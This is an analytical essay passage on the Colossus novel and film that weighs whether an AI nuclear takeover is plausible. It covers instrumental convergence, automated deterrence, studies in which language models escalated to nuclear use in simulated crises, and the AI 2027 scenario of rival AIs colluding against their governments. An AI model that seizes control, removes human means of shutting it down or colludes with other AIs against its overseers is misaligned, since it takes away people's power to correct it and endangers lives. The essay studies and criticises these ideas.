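Writers who cite the story in arguments about AI nearly always mean the film. Most use it as a warning, and few ask whether such a takeover could happen.

### Who cites the story

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) contains one of the few mentions of the story by AI researchers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is well known for doubting that people could control a superintelligent machine. The paper sorts AI failures by their consequences, by how deliberate and preventable they were, and by the project stage at which they arose. Most of its examples are real, but a few come from fiction, including the film, in which "the AI imprisons humanity to end conflict".

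Scott and Yampolskiy list mental, emotional, social and cultural consequences of the film's takeover but no physical ones, which is odd because the computers kill thousands of people. They also class the takeover as preventable only "with great difficulty". That is fair once Colossus is running, but the government could have prevented the takeover quite easily before then by not connecting the computer to the missiles.

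Few other named AI researchers seem to have discussed the story. Sci-fi Interfaces' study, also from 2019, covers the film's computer in far more detail, but the site is about the design of fictional technology.

The recent essays are mostly by critics and bloggers. Keith Roysdon revisited the film in *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (CrimeReads, 2026) after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Roysdon made the comparison with Colossus himself. He says that people on social media mostly brought up Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films.

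Roysdon's best observation is about a boy in the crowd that gathers to hear Colossus announce its plans. The boy is wearing a T-shirt with the Colossus logo, so somebody must be making and selling the shirts. He seems to be a fan, and he has no reason yet to fear the machine because both governments have lied about the missile attacks.

*We are all living inside of an obscure sci-fi film from 1970* (2026), a post on the personal blog Thanks for that, Jim, turns Forbin into a "smug, egotistical tech bro" who talks a weak President into handing over the country's defences. This portrayal fits the politics of 2026 better than the film itself. The post's opening summary leaves out Guardian, the Soviet rival, which makes the handover look like simple gullibility. Savino's *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* (2023) is unusual in starting from the book.

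In a magazine article on the film, Greg Kulon called Jones's novel "one of the more realistic and plausible" stories of AI takeover, but Hertling thought its technology "unrealistic for any time". The story's plausibility depends less on the technology than on four assumptions about how governments and machines would behave.

### Could a goal of peace lead to subjugation?

This idea is older than Jones's novels. Scott and Yampolskiy compare the film with Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), whose robots protect people to the point of stopping them from doing anything risky.

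Instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro argued for in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), explains how a machine with a limited goal might end up taking control. Suppose that the novel's Colossus wants only to prevent war. Even without hatred or ambition, it would have reasons for what it does. It punishes sabotage because war becomes more likely if people disarm its missiles. It joins forces with Guardian because Guardian is the one opponent that could fight it on equal terms. It watches people because they plot in private, and it orders a cleverer computer for the Isle of Wight because that computer would foresee more dangers.

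The argument depends on the machine having a goal it can never finish. A thermostat stops heating when the room is warm enough, but a machine that minimises the chance of war can always find something more to control, because peace this year doesn't guarantee peace next year. Colossus's builders allowed it to act only against a threat, but that rule doesn't prevent this, because Colossus decides what counts as a threat.

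An AI with a reason to take over might still not try. Governments often have some reason to seize a neighbour's territory, but mostly they don't, because the losses would be heavy and they care about other things too. Similarly, an AI that also cared about following orders might leave people in charge. This is a good objection to the claim that every capable AI would try to take over. It is weaker in the case of Colossus, because the Americans have made a takeover easy by giving it the missiles and making sure that nobody can stop it.

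Real programs sometimes reach a goal in ways that nobody wanted. Scott and Yampolskiy describe a student's program for playing five-in-a-row on an infinite board. It evolved to play moves extremely far away, which crashed its opponents' programs and won it the game. In another experiment, researchers rewarded simulated creatures for speed over the ground and got tall, rigid ones that fell over. These cases support the part of the argument about badly chosen goals, but they are weak evidence about seeking power, since a program that finds a way to crash its opponents by chance hasn't planned anything.

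### Would a government give up its off switch?

Critics find this the hardest part to accept. Speculiction thinks that the novel's premise requires "suspension of disbelief", and Mark Yon had similar doubts.

The argument for the premise comes from Schelling, who pointed out that a threat is more believable from a side that can't back out. A computer seems ideal for making such a threat, since it won't take into account how ruinous carrying it out would be unless somebody programs it to. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) tested whether the people being threatened would find a computer's threat more believable.

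Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Everyone read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. They ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in 2023, on about 1,060 more in February 2024 and on 117 Members of Parliament that October.

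In the first survey, people put the chance of a Russian launch about 12 percentage points higher when the computer was in charge. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would decide. For the second survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. People still found the automated threat more credible, but they were no longer significantly more willing to back down. Colossus has no override, so the first survey is closer to the novel.

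The MPs put the chance of a launch at 39.1 per cent with the computer and 38.5 per cent without it, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had given in.

So giving up control might make a threat somewhat more effective. That doesn't mean a government would do it, because these experiments surveyed the people being threatened, not the government that would have to accept the machine's risks. The public in the first survey thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely with the automated system, and an accident would be a disaster for the owner too. The respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system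 was on, whereas a real government would have to find some way to prove it.

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine, with a system called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once someone had turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. So a government that feared a surprise attack automated much of the process but still left the last step to a person. The government also kept the system secret, so Dead Hand couldn't have deterred anyone the way the President in the novel intends.

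In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an AI-based automated response system. Jones's worry that an enemy might get at the off switch is also reasonable. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. The premise is less silly than the critics suggest, but the novel relies on an extreme version of it, in which a government gives up any way of reversing its decision.

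### Would an unemotional machine make nuclear crises safer?

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a computer error and didn't pass the warning up. This story is a common and good argument for keeping humans in the loop, but it also shows how much can depend on one person's nerve. People more hopeful about automation argue that AI could process far more sensor data than people can, giving leaders fewer false alarms and more time.

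Forbin's government hoped that a machine without fear or hatred would also use better judgement. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence on this. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model also played itself once, making 21 games. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose their actual move from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident made a move more aggressive than the one the model had chosen.

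At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated lesser attacks. No model ever used any of the eight options on the list for making concessions or surrendering, however badly it was losing.

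GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It can't have panicked as a President might, but the deadline still made it far more aggressive. This weakens the novel's argument for a machine, because shortage of time was one of the main reasons for wanting one.

The 95 per cent figure warrants caution. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and no people played the same game for comparison. The rules also encouraged escalation, since the side that took the more forceful action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. According to some of the instructions, a model's opportunity might not come again.

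Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got a very different result. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked each one to recommend a response from a list of five. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Launches were far more common in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), where a model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game. The opponent couldn't retaliate, and a launch was certain to win. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition.

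All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, recommended them in under 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, and launched at least 93 per cent of the time in Touchent's. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one when answering a single question. Still, the studies suggest different conclusions about whether GPT-5.2 is safe in a crisis.

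Most surprisingly, Touchent found that when the model's side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In the Japanese runs it often brought up the moral cost or the millions of lives at stake, although the prompt mentioned neither. In English, it launched in 8 per cent of the runs in which it used moral words, compared with 65 per cent of the others. This suggests that leaving out human feeling might be a mistake, though it doesn't prove that the moral reasoning caused the restraint. Payne similarly wonders whether the taboo on nuclear weapons rests partly on fear, which affected Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

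A machine might well be better than people at recognising a false alarm. The novel's government also assumes that a machine would be more reluctant to fire, but these experiments give little support for that assumption.

### Would rival machines side with each other?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, contains a modern version of the link between Colossus and Guardian. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs both have goals their makers didn't intend. They negotiate a treaty and design a joint successor to enforce it. The two governments think the successor will keep the peace between them, but it serves the AIs' goals and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the American AI is loyal to people, and the Chinese one betrays its government in return for a share of the resources in space.

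The AIs in *AI 2027* want different things and make a deal because each can gain from it, whereas Jones's machines simply join together. That makes sense if both want to prevent war, because they have little to disagree about and the same people are trying to cut them off. But if Colossus wants to defend the United States and Guardian the Soviet Union, they ought to distrust each other as much as their owners do.

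Machines might get past this distrust more easily than governments, since two Presidents can't inspect each other's minds. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that programs which can read each other's code can cooperate even when each would normally do better by cheating. But today's AI developers can't reliably read a model's intentions from its inner workings, so it isn't clear that another AI could.

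Payne's games suggest that being similar isn't enough to make AIs cooperate. When Claude played a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. But Payne gave each model a country to lead and no way to join the other model against both governments, so the games don't show whether the models would have done so if they could. The premise that rival AIs would make a deal is the most speculative of the four. It's possible, but nobody has much evidence about how likely it is.

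### Human control in 2026

By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially admitted to having nuclear weapons.

These promises cover the decision to fire, but AI can affect much of what happens before it. The United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and its early warning is already partly automated. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that the integration of AI has begun without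 the safeguards it needs, and calls for new safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. A President with ten minutes to decide and an AI recommendation that nobody can check is still in the loop, but might add little to the decision. People tend to trust automated recommendations too readily, which researchers call automation bias.

The AI in question would also differ greatly from Colossus, a single machine sealed inside a mountain. A language model is a large file of numbers, and thousands of copies can run at once in ordinary data centres. Its developer can retrain it or stop offering it, but neither helps once other people have copies. No one could certify that it meets every specification, as Forbin does for Colossus, because developers train these models without writing out the rules they follow. Their answers can also be inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each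 crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions.

### Is the machine's peace better than nuclear war?

Colossus's defenders have a stronger case than Forbin's "Never!" suggests. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance over a century is about 63 per cent. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. The novel's Colossus kills two thousand people in Siberia and destroys Los Angeles, which is horrifying but involves far fewer deaths.

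Putting one authority in charge of the bomb is also a plausible idea. In 1946 the United States' Baruch Plan proposed that an international body control all dangerous atomic activities, with no country able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused. Colossus is a similar authority, and neither side can accuse it of favouring the other.

The 1 per cent figure is a guess. The world has had too few nuclear crises for anyone to know the real figure, and a lower one would make the case for Colossus much weaker. People also have other ways of reducing the risk. They cut the number of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to fewer than 13,000 now, without a machine forcing them to. This progress is fragile, however. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that arms control agreements built over decades have collapsed.

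John Locke made a more basic objection in 1689, in reply to those who wanted an absolute ruler to keep the peace. He thought it foolish for people to protect themselves from polecats and foxes by letting a lion devour them. A ruler strong enough to stop every war can also do whatever else it likes, and Colossus soon has plans for humanity that go well beyond preventing wars.

Colossus, at least as it behaves in the first novel, would be a better choice than all-out nuclear war. But when the President orders its activation, he is choosing between a risk of war, which he and his successors could keep trying to reduce, and a ruler that nobody will ever be able to remove.
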